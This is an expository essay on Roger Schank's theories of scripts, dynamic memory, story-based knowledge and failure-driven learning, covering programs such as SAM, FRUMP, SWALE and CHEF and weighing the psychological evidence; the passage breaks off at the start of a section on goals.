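# Roger Schank on what intelligence requires: stories, memory and failure

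## Who was Roger Schank, and what problem led him to stories?

Roger Schank (1946–2023) was an American researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science, the study of the mind by psychologists, linguists and computer scientists. He taught at Stanford University from 1968 to 1973 and at Yale from 1974 to 1989. At Yale he co-founded the journal *Cognitive Science* (1977) and founded the Cognitive Science Society (1979). He then moved to Northwestern University, where he set up the Institute for the Learning Sciences with a ten-year, $30 million grant from Andersen Consulting and turned much of his effort to educational software. He wrote more than 125 academic articles and 30 books, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*. In his AI work, he kept returning to the question of what a mind or a machine needs to be intelligent. After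 some twenty years, he concluded that it needs a large memory of experiences, kept as stories.

At first, Schank wanted a computer to get the meaning out of a sentence, partly for machine translation. People can move between languages, so he supposed that the mind must hold meanings in a form that belongs to no language. From the late 1960s he developed a notation for such meanings, called conceptual dependency, which represented many verbs with a handful of basic actions. One of these, the transfer of possession, covered what "give", "take", "buy" and "sell" have in common.

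Schank soon had trouble applying the notation because speakers leave things out. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) recalled an exchange in which someone offers chocolate and gets the reply "I just had an ice cream cone." To understand this as a no, the listener must work out that having the chocolate would lead to eating it, that eating it would bring a certain satisfaction, and that the speaker has already had that satisfaction. Schank's group therefore tried to link the sentences of a text by chains of cause and effect. For some texts, reasoning alone cannot supply the chain. The sentence "John went into a restaurant" doesn't imply that John will order and later pay, but readers know he will because they have eaten in restaurants.

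### The restaurant script

To give a program the same advantage, Schank and the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson came up with the script, a stored set of expectations about what happens next in a familiar situation. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), they meant scripts for mundane events. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand*, also from 1975, sets out a script for eating in a restaurant from the customer's point of view. It has roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier), a reason (hunger) and four scenes, and within each scene one action makes the next possible. Schank tried the script on a three-sentence story in which John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger but finds it tasteless, and asks the waitress to yell at the chef.

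| Scene | Steps in the script | What the story states | What a program can fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | Go in, find a table, go to it, sit down | John went in | He found a table and sat down |
| Ordering | Get the menu, look at it, decide, tell the waitress | He ordered a hamburger | He saw a menu and gave his order to a waitress |
| Eating | Get the food, eat it | He found it tasteless | The hamburger came and he ate some of it |
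| Exiting | Ask for the check, tip, pay the cashier, leave | Nothing | He paid and left, unless the text goes on to deny it |

The script also explains why the story can use "the" the first time it mentions the waitress without confusing readers, since the restaurant script already includes a waitress. John's complaint doesn't fit any of the four scenes, so Schank put it in a smaller script for complaining, which other service situations can share.

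A program also has to call up a script at the right time. Words such as "diner" or "out to eat", or a mention of hunger, should call up the restaurant script, but a sentence about fuel oil being delivered to the restaurant should not. Some stories have no script. If John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and goes to get some arsenic, a reader makes sense of the story by using knowledge about goals and the means people use to reach them. Schank and Abelson called this kind of knowledge "plans".

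### SAM, FRUMP and ATRANS

Schank's students turned the idea into working programs. One was SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), which Schank (1991) dated to 1976 in *Where's the AI?*. It summarised, paraphrased and translated newspaper stories and answered questions about them. SAM converted each sentence into conceptual dependency, looked for a script with a matching event, predicted what should come next, and merged each later sentence into the script.

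Some of SAM's answers survive in *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of university course notes. In one story a waiter has no hot dogs, so John orders a hamburger, which comes burnt, and he leaves. When asked whether John sat down, SAM answered "Probably." When asked whether he paid, it answered that he didn't, because he was angry about the hamburger and walked out. From a news report of a welcome at Peking airport, it inferred that the Albanian premier and his wife had flown to China. None of these facts is in the texts. But SAM was slow and could handle only a few stories in a few domains.

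Gerald DeJong, another of Schank's students, built a program that handled a wider range of stories in less detail. In *Skimming Stories in Real Time*, DeJong (1979) complained that most language programs were toys that could process little beyond the examples they were built for. His program, FRUMP (Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program), took its stories from the United Press International news wire, so they were new to both the program and its programmers. It had a "sketchy script" of what was likely to happen in each kind of situation, and it extracted only the most important points. It produced summaries in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and it processed stories faster than they came in.

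Schank estimated that, as of 1978, FRUMP covered roughly fifty domains and succeeded on about 75% of the stories within them. That figure leaves out every wire story for which FRUMP had no script. FRUMP could also pick the wrong script. Given a headline about the Pope's death shaking the Western Hemisphere, it reported that the Pope had died and that there had been an earthquake.

The branch of the US Defense Department that had paid for FRUMP now wanted to use it. So Schank hired people to code knowledge into the program, which was an odd thing for a university laboratory to do. After a year, FRUMP was only slightly more robust, and the sponsor was annoyed.

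He later tried again commercially, through a company called Cognitive Systems, with FRUMP as the intended product. The company instead built ATRANS, which read the messages that international banks send each other to transfer money. Schank described it as a FRUMP for a single, very narrow domain. It worked, and by 1991 several banks were using it and the US Coast Guard had a version. But it took about thirty person-years, on top of the work that had gone into SAM and FRUMP, and its programmers complained that they had come to do AI and were sorting out abbreviations for the names of banks. By a crude estimate, covering all fifty of FRUMP's domains at that rate would have taken 1,500 person-years, though some of the work would surely have carried over from one domain to another.

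### Why scripts were not enough

Two things were wrong, and better programming would not have cured either.

A script doesn't change when a program uses it to process a story. SAM could have processed a hundred stories about burnt hamburgers and still predicted that the next hamburger would be cooked properly. Schank conceded in 1980 that AI programs remembered very little, and he considered this a central problem. "Intelligence entails learning," he wrote in 1991, and he accepted that by this definition nobody had yet done any AI.

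The other problem was the amount of knowledge a program needed. Schank noted that outsiders expect a program that handles fifty examples to be about the same size as one that handles five, or perhaps twice as large. In real domains it is more than ten times as large, because the possibilities multiply. No laboratory can enter all that knowledge by hand. A program that learned from what it read might do some of that work itself, so it made sense to look for one solution to both problems.

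Psychologists had found that people who read stories about a visit to the dentist and a visit to the doctor tended to mix them up afterwards. Scripts didn't explain this. If memory files each story with its own copy of the dentist script or the doctor script, the two should stay separate. A broader script for visits to any health professional could explain the confusion, but people might also confuse a dentist's office with an accountant's, which would require an even broader script. Schank concluded that people don't keep a ready-made dentist script in memory, but assemble one when they need it from parts they also use on many other occasions.

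Schank was already working on how memory stores experiences. In *Retrieving Information from an Episodic Memory*, Schank and Kolodner (1979) complained that research on language understanding had largely neglected how to organise particular experiences, and described CYRUS, a program whose memory they modelled on human memory. The theory that grew out of this work became the book *Dynamic Memory* (1982), whose terms Schank used throughout his later writing.

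People assemble scripts using parts from *memory organization packets*, or MOPs. A MOP groups experiences that share a setting or purpose, and people draw expectations from them. Suppose that at the dentist's you read a magazine with holes in all the pictures, and the dentist then pokes you in the eye with the drill. You store the magazine with your memories of other waiting rooms, and the injury with your memories of other dental treatment. Months later, you may remember the magazine but not whose waiting room it was in. The same grouping lets you know what to do in a lawyer's waiting room the first time you enter one. Schank thought that people could not have this ability to predict without also having imperfect memory.

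An *index* is a label that memory uses to store an experience and find it again. Say you have a fight with your child in a Burger King. For that fight to come back to you during another one in a McDonald's, you need to have labeled it as a fight with a child, not only as a fight in a Burger King. Schank concluded that an intelligent person labels experiences as generally as possible in order to use them often.

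*Reminding* happens when a new experience shares an index with an old one and so retrieves it. At Legal Seafood, a restaurant in Boston, customers paid before they ate. Someone who has eaten there once, and later has to pay first somewhere else, remembers Legal Seafood and everything else that happened on that visit, and can use the memory to predict what will happen next. A single unusual dinner can therefore supply expectations, as a script does. Schank thought reminding was the ordinary means of understanding, so that understanding a new restaurant means finding the old one most like it.

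Scripts stayed the same however often they were used, so Schank proposed a *dynamic memory*, whose organisation changes with each experience it processes. A small child's idea of going to a restaurant may include getting into the car, because every trip has begun that way. With more outings, and some knowledge of how other people eat out, the child separates the car from the restaurant. Similarly, an adult who keeps coming across restaurants that charge first eventually forms a separate expectation for them and is no longer reminded of Legal Seafood.

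MOPs do not explain why an experience in one setting reminds someone of an experience in a very different one. To account for such remindings, Schank proposed a more abstract structure, the *thematic organization packet* or TOP, which links experiences by their pattern of goals and outcomes. In his stock example, which comes from *Dynamic Memory* and is retold in *Information Is Surprises* (Schank, 1996), he complained to a friend that his wife always overcooked his steak. This reminded the friend of a barber in England who, thirty years earlier, would not cut his hair as short as he wanted. Steaks and haircuts have little in common, but in both cases one person asked another for a service and the other stopped short of what he had asked for. This is a single anecdote, and people's memories may not make such jumps often, but it shows the kind of match the theory has to explain.

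The same anecdote shows *case-based reasoning*, which means solving a new problem by retrieving a similar past one and adapting its solution. The friend's haircut suggests that people hold back when a request seems too extreme to be meant. Schank could therefore guess that the cook thought he wanted his meat too rare. He asked, and that was the reason. He could then store the steak and the haircut together, with the explanation, for the next time somebody did less than he had asked.

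The theory did not reduce the amount of knowledge required. If anything, it made the amount matter more, because a memory that reasons from cases is only as good as its stock of cases. Schank came to see this as a fact about intelligence and not just an engineering problem, and he developed the idea in *Tell Me a Story* (1990). He argued there that people are story-telling machines who rarely say anything they have not said before, and that conversation depends on finding the right thing to say at the right time. This is easy for a grandfather with three stories, but with thousands of stories the hard part is finding the right one quickly, so Schank thought researchers could not even begin to work on the problem with small programs.

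Using stories also avoided some of the typing. In ASK TOM, a system his institute described in 1991, experts explained what they knew on video, and the program only had to index and retrieve the clips, without fully representing what the experts were talking about. Schank acknowledged that such a system would not be wholly intelligent.

By the 1990s, Schank held that a person's knowledge consists largely of stories, their own and other people's, labeled so that the person can recall the right one in a new situation. He thought memory changes when a person's expectations fail and they have to explain why. The person's goals determine which events deserve attention and what lesson to file them under.

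## Is human knowledge made of stories, and how does a mind find the right one?

Schank put this view most boldly in *Knowledge and Memory* (Schank and Abelson, 1995), an essay with Robert Abelson, his partner in the work on scripts. They defended three propositions. The first is that virtually all human knowledge rests on stories about past experiences. The second is that people interpret new experiences in terms of old stories. The third is that what people remember of an experience depends on whether and how they tell it to others, and that these retold memories make up a person's "remembered self". They admitted that they were prone to overstatement because they wanted to bring out their differences with other psychologists.

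Schank and Abelson argued that even what seems a plain fact, such as "I was born in New York," is a very short story, and that memory has no "birthplace" slot for a person to look up. Nobody remembers their own birth, so people know about it only because somebody told them. Schank had two stories about his. One explained why he was born in Manhattan when his parents lived in Brooklyn, and the other was about how his parents, both overzealous Air Force officers, briefly gave him the middle name Wilco. He might tell both stories to a listener with time to spare, but only the six-word version to one in a hurry.

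They treated "Stanford is in California" in the same way. Schank had taught there for five years and could work out where it was from any of hundreds of memories. They thought most people learned "whales are mammals" by rote at school and never used it again, and that their real knowledge of whales comes from the story of Jonah or a trip to Sea World.

Their reason was that people have knowledge in order to use it, whether to answer questions, make plans or give advice, and that a theory of memory should start from those uses. That seems fair as a point about method, but the Stanford example proves less than they wanted. A memory of a Stanford seminar yields "California" only if something in the memory, or attached to it, already places the campus there, and that something looks a lot like a fact.

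### What telling does to a memory

To compose a story about a week of touring English castles, someone has to search through the whole week, pick the events a friend might want to hear about and put them in order. Schank and Abelson thought that people do most of this work once and then reuse the result, so each later telling is much the same or a little shorter. If you describe a great restaurant but leave out the park you visited beforehand, the park eventually drops out of the story, while a detail you invented for effect may become a permanent part of it.

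On this account, memory keeps the gist of the story, and the teller finds new words each time. The authors also call this gist an index, which stretches the word beyond its usual sense of a label. To show how far the words can vary, Schank asked a student with acting experience to tell one story for several purposes. The student had driven his Volvo into a concrete planter at a gas station. To make a point about his eyesight, he focused on the gap in his right visual field and left out the police. Playing a man who wanted a job as a driver, he said he was going about three miles an hour and had "nudged" the planter. He told his mother that he was fine and would pay for the damage.

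The student did this on request. Most people settle on one version and, the authors thought, come to believe it. Some evidence for this comes from Ross and Holmberg (1990), who asked husbands and wives about events such as their first date, up to twenty years earlier, and found a surprising number of disagreements. The wives recalled more details and said they had retold the story more often. But they may have retold it more often because they remembered it better.

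To show what happens to an experience that nobody tells, the authors imagine a man who spends a day alone. He gets a haircut, buys groceries, shops for shoes and fills out tax forms, and he never mentions the day to anyone or thinks it over. He will still recognise the grocery store next week, because each event updates what he knows about events of its kind, much as MOPs do in Schank's earlier theory. But the links between the events disappear, so he can't recall the day as a unit. If someone asks how he got to the store, he can only infer that he walked, because it was June, the store is close, and he usually walks in good weather.

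On Schank's account, someone who wants to forget a bad experience should tell it once, soon afterward, and then never again. Telling it replaces the raw memory with an edited version, which also fades if it isn't repeated.

Schank and Abelson had little direct evidence for any of this, and one experiment seemed to contradict them. Lassiter, Pezzo and Apple (1993) had people listen to a standard story and let only some of them retell it. A week later, those who hadn't retold it remembered the facts better. Critics objected that the tellers had told the story to a computer. The story was also somebody else's, whereas Schank and Abelson's claim concerns experiences that matter to the teller's self-image. They proposed a better test, in which each person prepares two stories and tells only one, but knew of nobody who had tried it.

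### Knowledge that doesn't fit

Schank and Abelson distinguished a "very strong" theory, on which all knowledge is stories, from a "strong" one, and conceded that the very strong theory has problems. If every word were a story, people would have to understand a sentence by combining stories, a position they called unsupportable. They also accepted that arithmetic and grammar have little to do with stories. For example, English speakers say "I can hardly wait" and never "I can wait hardly", and neither Schank nor Abelson could say why.

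They replied that people seldom talk about such things. Nobody discusses theorems over a family dinner, and when someone gives a great speech we don't praise the microphone. This is true enough, but it changes the subject from what people know to what they talk about. By the end of the essay, the claim covers knowledge only "from the point of view of the social functions of knowledge". The publisher's description of *Knowledge and Memory* also calls stories the basic ingredients of *social* knowledge. This claim is much narrower and much easier to defend than one about all knowledge.

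The essay appeared in *Knowledge and Memory* (1995) with twelve commentaries, whose titles show how divided the reception was. Stephen Read and Lynn Miller called stories fundamental to meaning and memory. William Brewer, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, called the claim that essentially all knowledge is made of stories "certainly wrong". Abelson and Schank titled their reply "So all knowledge isn't stories?"

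Brewer had long divided memory differently. Psychologists usually distinguished two kinds, episodic memory for particular experiences and semantic memory for general facts and word meanings, but the title of Brewer (1982), *Personal Memory, Generic Memory, And Skill*, names three. Stories about one's own life belong with personal memory, and much of memory is of the other two kinds. A person can keep the skill of riding a bicycle, for example, without remembering a single lesson. Brewer's research profile at the University of Illinois also separates generic structures, such as schemas, from mental models, which people do not hold ready-made. Someone with no old lock story to draw on may use a mental model to picture how an unfamiliar lock must have jammed.

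Schank and Abelson denied that semantic memory exists separately, and in 1995 they could fairly say that the evidence from people with amnesia was unclear. In *Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory*, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) then described three young people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for remembering events. One was injured at birth and the others at about four and nine years old. None of them could reliably recall what had happened earlier in the day, and they had trouble finding their way around familiar places. Yet all three had attended mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge fell between low average and average.

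These cases are awkward for anyone who thinks that people work out facts from remembered stories. The person with damage from birth had no chance to store episodes before the damage. Schank and Abelson might reply that the three had lost the memory that holds stories but kept the one that collects general knowledge about shops and tax forms. But they would then be conceding most of what was in dispute. They had called that general store "on its face analogous to the notions of semantic memory", and insisted only that it grows out of experience, which few psychologists would deny. The disagreement was about whether people need to go back to a story to use a fact, and these three apparently didn't.

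Memory for episodes does seem to help people learn facts. In *Charting the Acquisition of Semantic Knowledge in a Case of Developmental Amnesia*, Gardiner, Brandt and colleagues (2008) taught new facts to Jon, one of the original three. He learned some of them, but he retained less from one trial to the next than other people did and was generally worse at saying where he had learned them.

### Three stories or ten thousand

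Even if much knowledge takes other forms, people keep stories and find them when they need them. In Schank and Abelson's example, John tells Bill that he cannot decide whether to marry Mary or Jane. Just saying "Mary" would be useless advice, so Bill does better to tell John about someone who faced a similar choice and how it worked out.

To find that story, Bill has to get from John's words to something in his own memory. On Schank and Abelson's account, he does so in four steps:

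1. He listens for elements that he has used to label stories of his own. These may be goals, plans, beliefs or lessons, and also places, attitudes and decisions.
2. He uses them as indexes to search his memory. Exactly the same thing never happens twice, so he in effect asks himself whether he ever had a similar goal for a similar reason.
3. When a story turns up, he interprets John's situation in terms of it and mostly stops processing what John says.
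4. He tells the story back, adapted to John.

They say understanding is "really the process of index-extraction", so two people who have different stories, or who label their stories differently, will understand John differently.

Beliefs make good indexes to stories. Abelson once interviewed volunteers who firmly believed in extrasensory perception and asked them why. One after another, they told him about something that had happened to them, rather than citing data or the feats of some famous psychic. One man said he had sent his six-month-old son a telepathic message to turn his head, and the baby had turned it. Schank and Abelson noticed that the believers in God they knew tended instead to give general reasons, or said that everyone in the family believed.

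People who stop at the first good match take in little of anyone else's story because they are busy with their own. They listen properly when their own story is missing a piece, or when it supports a belief they aren't sure they hold.

Schank and Abelson defend calling this understanding by imagining a listener who knows only three stories. Whatever he is told, he replies with the closest of the three, and we wouldn't say that he understands much. If he knew 10,000 stories and had sound principles for choosing among them, he would still be doing exactly the same thing. But his replies would seem apt, even profound, and few people would dispute that he had understood. They conclude that, since we cannot look inside people's heads, we can judge understanding only by how well the story a listener tells fits the one he heard.

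The argument depends heavily on the "sound principles". Almost any rule will do for choosing among three stories, but with 10,000 a crude rule will keep bringing up the wrong one. A better rule has to pick out what matters in each case, which is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding. So the process may be identical in outline while nearly all of the intelligence lies in choosing the indexes. Schank would probably not have minded this conclusion, but it means his theory needs a good account of what those indexes are.

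### The steak and the haircut

Schank's favourite example was an overcooked steak that reminded his friend Abelson of a haircut in England. Labels such as "meat" or "barber" would not have linked the two events, so the index had to be the pattern they share, a service that stopped short of the request. Schank called this "an identical index match". He thought it obvious that Abelson had built such an index, because he could not have recalled the haircut without one.

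The index has to contain the disappointment as well as the request, since Abelson had presumably had many satisfactory haircuts and none of those came to mind. Both stories also lacked an explanation. Schank and Abelson think that when people compare two such puzzles, they start to form a new belief, in this case about how others treat extreme requests.

The authors give another example, which raises the question of how abstract an index should be. Someone watches a wrecking ball hit a concrete pillar again and again with little result, and remembers a bullfight in Spain where the matador kept failing to kill the bull. Several patterns would link the two: a frustrated spectator, an inept worker, a blocked goal, or a noble victim that holds out against the odds. The authors prefer a more specific pattern, in which the spectator expects a worker to choose a method that suits the task, sees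 him choose badly, and also wants to see the job done cleanly. They may be right, but they arrived at this pattern after the reminding had happened, and the other patterns fit too.

Anecdotes like these are also biased toward strange connections. People notice when a steak reminds them of a haircut, but nobody writes it down when a steak reminds them of another steak.

### What do people get reminded of?

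Some of the evidence that Schank and Abelson cite points towards less abstract indexes. They retell an unpublished study by the anthropologist Volney Stefflre of remote Chilean villages in the early 1960s, where Peace Corps volunteers had arrived to offer help. The villagers had met soldiers, teachers and officials, but nobody so earnest and talkative. They eventually decided from the volunteers' manner that they were ministers, although the volunteers' aims did not fit that role at all. The villagers treated them with reverence and ignored their advice on medicine and sewage.

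Abelson found something similar in an experiment with Lamb and Lalljee (1992). Participants read about a man on an aeroplane with an odd package under his seat and an ill woman beside him, who hands the stewardess a note. People judged that he was hijacking the plane when an earlier sketch had presented him as a typical terrorist, but usually thought he was getting help for the woman when it had presented him as a typical embezzler. The researchers concluded that people prefer to match on the main actor's character when they can, but acknowledged that they did not know which kinds of likeness dominate in general.

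Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus tested this directly in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (1993). Participants read a set of short stories. About a week later, they read new ones and wrote down any old stories that came to mind. In one old story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk offers him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. One new story had the same plot, with countries and computers in place of hawks and feathers. Another kept the bird and the hunter but changed the plot, so that the bird gives up her feathers first and the hunter shoots her anyway.

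The researchers varied the kinds of likeness separately. In one of their experiments, people recalled the old story at these rates:

| What the new story shared with the old one | Old story recalled |
|---|---|
| Similar characters, similar events and the same plot | 56% |
| Similar characters and events, but a different plot | 53% |
| Similar events and the same plot, but different characters | 12% |
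| Similar events only | 9% |

Similar characters raised recall by 44 percentage points, whether or not the plots matched, while a shared plot raised it by three. The gap was smaller in another of the experiments, but surface likeness still had the larger effect. People could see the deeper likeness once they had both stories in front of them, and they judged stories with matching plots to be a sounder basis for drawing conclusions, but they didn't recall those stories very often.

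This result counts against treating the steak and the haircut as typical of everyday reminding. It counts less against the claim that such remindings happen at all, since 12% is some way above zero. Schank and Abelson could also object to the materials. They had complained that experiments on storytelling used stories that meant nothing to the participants, and people in a laboratory who read about a hawk have little reason to label the story with a goal or a lesson.

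Other researchers found more reminding by structure. Schank and Abelson mention work by Colleen Seifert and colleagues in which reading a story that illustrated a proverb made other stories illustrating the same proverb easier to process. However, Seifert and her colleagues, including Abelson, reported in *Memory Connections Between Thematically Similar Episodes* (1986) that such links depended on readers' strategies. Reading about a theme did not automatically remind readers of an earlier story that shared it.

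Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar (2000), in *How Analogies Are Generated*, suspected that the usual experiments were at fault because the researchers supplied the old stories. They asked people to think of their own analogies for a problem about a government deficit. Most of the analogies had little in common with the problem on the surface but matched its underlying structure. When Blanchette and Dunbar supplied the stories themselves, people again retrieved mainly the ones that resembled the problem on the surface.

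The participants who made up their own analogies had a lifetime of memories to search and were told to search them. Nobody knows how many equally good matches in memory they missed. So it seems people can connect a steak to a haircut, but mostly when they have some reason to look for a connection. Abelson may have had one, because his friend had just finished complaining and it was his turn to speak.

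## Why would intelligence need failure and goals?

Schank thought that people look for such connections when an expectation fails. When a new event matches a story they already know, they would rather not think about it. Whether it matches depends on what they are used to. Schank and Abelson point out that if everyone walked around with a thumb in their mouth, nobody would ask why a particular person did.

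Learning then depends on explaining the failure. Collins (1985), in *Teleology + Bugs = Explanations*, noted that he and Schank had argued this three years earlier, and that a program built on the idea would have to know what kind of explanation to look for. Schank and Leake (1989), in *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, gave an answer. Suppose a guidebook recommends a restaurant and the meal is bad. "The chef is incompetent" explains the meal, but the diner learns only that incompetent chefs cook badly. He also needs to know why he expected a good meal. With a few details added, the example shows the whole cycle:

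1. **Expectation.** The guide praises the restaurant, so he expects to eat well.
2. **Failure.** The food is bad.
3. **Question.** He asks why it was bad and why he had expected otherwise.
4. **Explanation.** He sees that the restaurant advertises in the guide, and suspects that the guide is kind to its advertisers.
5. **Search for an earlier failure of the same kind.** He remembers a dreary hotel that he chose from a magazine full of hotel advertisements.
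6. **Generalisation.** He concludes that reviewers can't be trusted about advertisers.
7. **Changed memory.** He stores both disappointments with that lesson, and expects less of the next such review.

The search may also come before the explanation, because remembering an old failure can suggest what went wrong this time. Schank and Leake describe a Yale program called ALFRED that read arguments about economics. It accepted that $55 billion of credit card debt was a lot, then read that this was a negligible part of $1.23 trillion in total credit. Later it read that a small gasoline tax would cut consumption by 100,000 gallons a day, which seemed too large an effect. Its rule of thumb about amounts had failed again, so ALFRED retrieved the credit card case. Comparing the two cases could suggest that an amount is large or small only in relation to a total.

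Schank and Leake argued that only an explanation shows which details of an event matter. The time of day is probably irrelevant when a car breaks down, but it may matter in a crash at 2 a.m. if that is when the bars close. Without an explanation, a learner can only note what tends to occur together, as another Yale program, IPP, did with news stories about terrorism. From stories about two bombings in India that had each killed two people, it generalized that bombings in India always kill two people.

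### What the label on a failure contains

When Schank and Abelson discuss the wrecking ball that reminded a spectator of a bullfight, they say that an index based on a failure is made of "interrelated goals, expectations, events and explanations". In this case the parts are roughly these:

| Part of the index | Demolition | Bullfight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To see the pillar brought down cleanly | To see the bull killed cleanly |
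| Expectation | The operator will choose a method that suits the job | The matador will do the same |
| Outcome | The ball hits the pillar again and again with little result | The sword strikes the bull again and again with little effect |
| Cause | The operator's method is wrong for the job | The matador's method is wrong too |

As with the steak and the haircut, the index is based mainly on the disappointment. It leaves out the noise of the diesel engine and the peeling paint on the crane, though a spectator could wonder about those too.

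One difficulty is that the index includes the cause, yet people are supposed to search memory partly to find the cause. This is a problem because sometimes nobody knows what went wrong. It hardly matters at the demolition, since anyone could see that the method was poor.

### The death of Swale

Swale was the best three-year-old racehorse of 1984. A few days after a major victory he was found dead in his stall, and nobody ever discovered why. Schank and Abelson asked the students in a graduate seminar to explain his death. The students suggested murder plots, drug overdoses and stress, and became more inventive the harder their teachers pushed. One idea, known as the "Janis Joplin Memorial Reminding", was that Swale had become too rich too young and had ruined himself with fast living.

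Schank and Abelson took this to show that even new explanations are old stories rewritten to fit. The Joplin theory certainly is one. But the students had no medical evidence, and their teacher kept asking for more explanations, so they had little to work with except old stories. A vet with a blood sample might not have relied on them.

Schank and Leake's program, also called SWALE, had to explain the same death. It started from the type of failure, which it could use to search for the cause. According to the program's expectations, a racehorse races for a few years, lives on a stud farm for a few more and then dies, so it classed the death as premature. It then retrieved its stored explanations for early deaths in animals, one of which was being run over. It rejected this one because people would have been watching a valuable horse carefully.

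SWALE then looked for anything else unusual about the horse and found that he was in exceptionally good physical condition. The combination of fitness and death led it to the case of the jogger Jim Fixx, whose exertions had overtaxed a hereditary heart defect. Because joggers are usually human, the program had to adapt this explanation to a horse that exerted itself in races. It also generated the explanation that Swale had eaten something poisonous in a restaurant, but rejected it because horses don't normally eat in restaurants.

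The program kept the best explanation for later cases. It could check that an explanation was consistent with what it already knew, but it could not find out whether Swale really had a bad heart. A person who learns by explaining failures can also learn something false, because a plausible wrong explanation changes memory just as a right one does.

### CHEF and the soggy broccoli

*Case-based Planning* (Hammond, 1986), a dissertation that Schank supervised, describes CHEF, a program that invented recipes, mostly Szechwan ones. It began with ten recipes. When a user asked for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, CHEF took its recipe for beef with green beans, replaced the beans with broccoli and tested the new recipe in a simulated kitchen. The broccoli was supposed to be crisp, but it came out soggy.

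CHEF used rules about cooking to trace the problem back to its cause. Beef gives off liquid as it fries, and the broccoli was frying in the same pan. More generally, a side effect of one step had spoiled a condition that another step needed at the same time. CHEF stored repair strategies under general descriptions like this one, a version of Schank's TOPs. The repair here was to fry the beef and broccoli separately, then combine them.

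CHEF then stored the new recipe under the goals it satisfied and the problem it avoided, and marked the combination of meat and crisp vegetables as a warning sign. When the user next asked for chicken with snow peas, CHEF predicted that the snow peas would turn soggy. It already had two chicken recipes, but it started from the beef and broccoli because that recipe dealt with the problem.

CHEF later had to correct some of its lessons. A strawberry soufflé fell because the fruit added too much liquid, so CHEF put in more egg white. This also worked for raspberries and kirsch. But when Hammond asked for a chocolate soufflé while strawberry was the only kind CHEF knew, the extra egg white made it dry, and CHEF had to take some out.

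CHEF created 21 new recipes. Of the 20 that Hammond describes individually, about eight went wrong at first, and many of the others succeeded because of what CHEF had learned from those eight. But Hammond chose the requests, some to cause failures and some to test whether CHEF had retained what it learned. He also supplied the rules of cause and effect, so CHEF already had the rules that explained how broccoli gets soggy when it learned to predict that problem.

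Hammond had a practical reason for concentrating on failures, since explanations take a lot of work to construct. Gerald DeJong, who had earlier written the news-skimming program FRUMP, was working on programs that explained every step of a successful plan in order to drop the unnecessary ones. CHEF built an explanation only when something went wrong, and Hammond admitted that it could therefore keep a needlessly complicated recipe forever, as long as the dish came out well. Failure is a good sign that there is something to learn, but a learner who waits for it will miss some improvements.

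### Do people learn more from what surprises them?

Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, tested whether people remember departures from a script better than its routine parts. They gave 24 Stanford students five minutes to read six stories about everyday activities, such as seeing a doctor or eating in a restaurant. Each story contained about twenty routine actions, three interruptions and three irrelevant remarks. After about ten minutes on another task, the students wrote down what they remembered.

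| Kind of statement | The sort of thing it covers | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | The customer can't read the French menu | 60% |
| Distraction | The waiter spills soup on the customer | 56% |
| Error | The customer orders a hamburger and gets a hot dog | 42% |
| Routine action | The customer looks at the menu | 38% |
| Irrelevant remark | The waitress has red hair | 32% |

Overall, the students recalled 53% of the interruptions, clearly more than of the routine actions. That fits Schank's view, but the details fit it less well. The errors are the clearest failures of expectation in the list, yet students did not recall them reliably better than routine actions. A restaurant script doesn't predict irrelevant remarks, such as one about red hair, either, and students recalled those least. The students seem to have remembered what got in the way of somebody's goal, whether or not it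 was the most unexpected thing in the story. Since they only had to recall the stories, the experiment can't show whether anyone's expectations about restaurants changed.

*Contextual prediction errors reorganize naturalistic episodic memories in time* (2021) examined whether a failed prediction changes an existing memory. People watched a film that led them to expect one sequence of events and then showed them another. Afterward, they remembered the order of the older events less well and the new sequence better. This is close to what Schank meant by a dynamic memory, but the change was in what people remembered about the film, and Schank was mostly interested in lessons that carry over to other situations.

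A possible mechanism is reconsolidation, in which recalling an established memory makes it unstable and open to change for some hours. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors*, a 2023 review, describes a prediction error as a prerequisite for this. According to *Parameters of Memory Reconsolidation*, research on fear suggests that a small error updates the old memory, while a large one creates a separate memory that competes with it. Schank's theory needs both outcomes, since a diner may revise what he expects of restaurants in general or remember one restaurant as an exception. But *Parameters of Memory Reconsolidation* studied how people learn lists of objects, and the researchers could not readily apply the idea to their own results. *Unexpected Twists* (2024), a study of plot twists, treats it as an open question whether and how prediction errors affect memory.

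When nothing contradicts an expectation, people may later remember it as something that happened. *False Memories for Ending of Events* (2023) reports experiments in which some people who saw a video stop abruptly later recalled an ending it hadn't shown. The researchers think these people had imagined what came next, and after a week could no longer tell it from what they had seen.

Confident mistakes make a good test of Schank's idea because people are more surprised to learn they were wrong. In general-knowledge quizzes, people who learn the right answer tend to correct their confident mistakes more often than their hesitant ones, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. Surprise may not be the only reason, because people are usually confident about subjects they already know something about, and that knowledge makes a correction easier to remember.

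Some trials found that students understood an idea better when they struggled with a problem before anyone taught them the method, and others found that they did better when the teaching came first. Beginners in subjects such as algebra often learn more from studying solved problems than from trying to solve the same problems. Small children copy adults' actions without getting them wrong first.

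Schank's own programs also relied on learning from others without failing first. Schank and Leake's stock example of a stored explanation is "killed for the insurance money", which most people know from films and have never had to work out for themselves. Hammond supplied CHEF's first ten recipes. It is therefore hard to maintain that all learning starts with failure. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that a learner can use a failure to find which of its expectations needs attention, and use a goal to help decide whether the failure is worth the trouble.

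### Whose goals?

Schank made two claims about goals, which he did not always distinguish. First, people and programs compare experiences in terms of goals. Second, a learner must have wants of its own.

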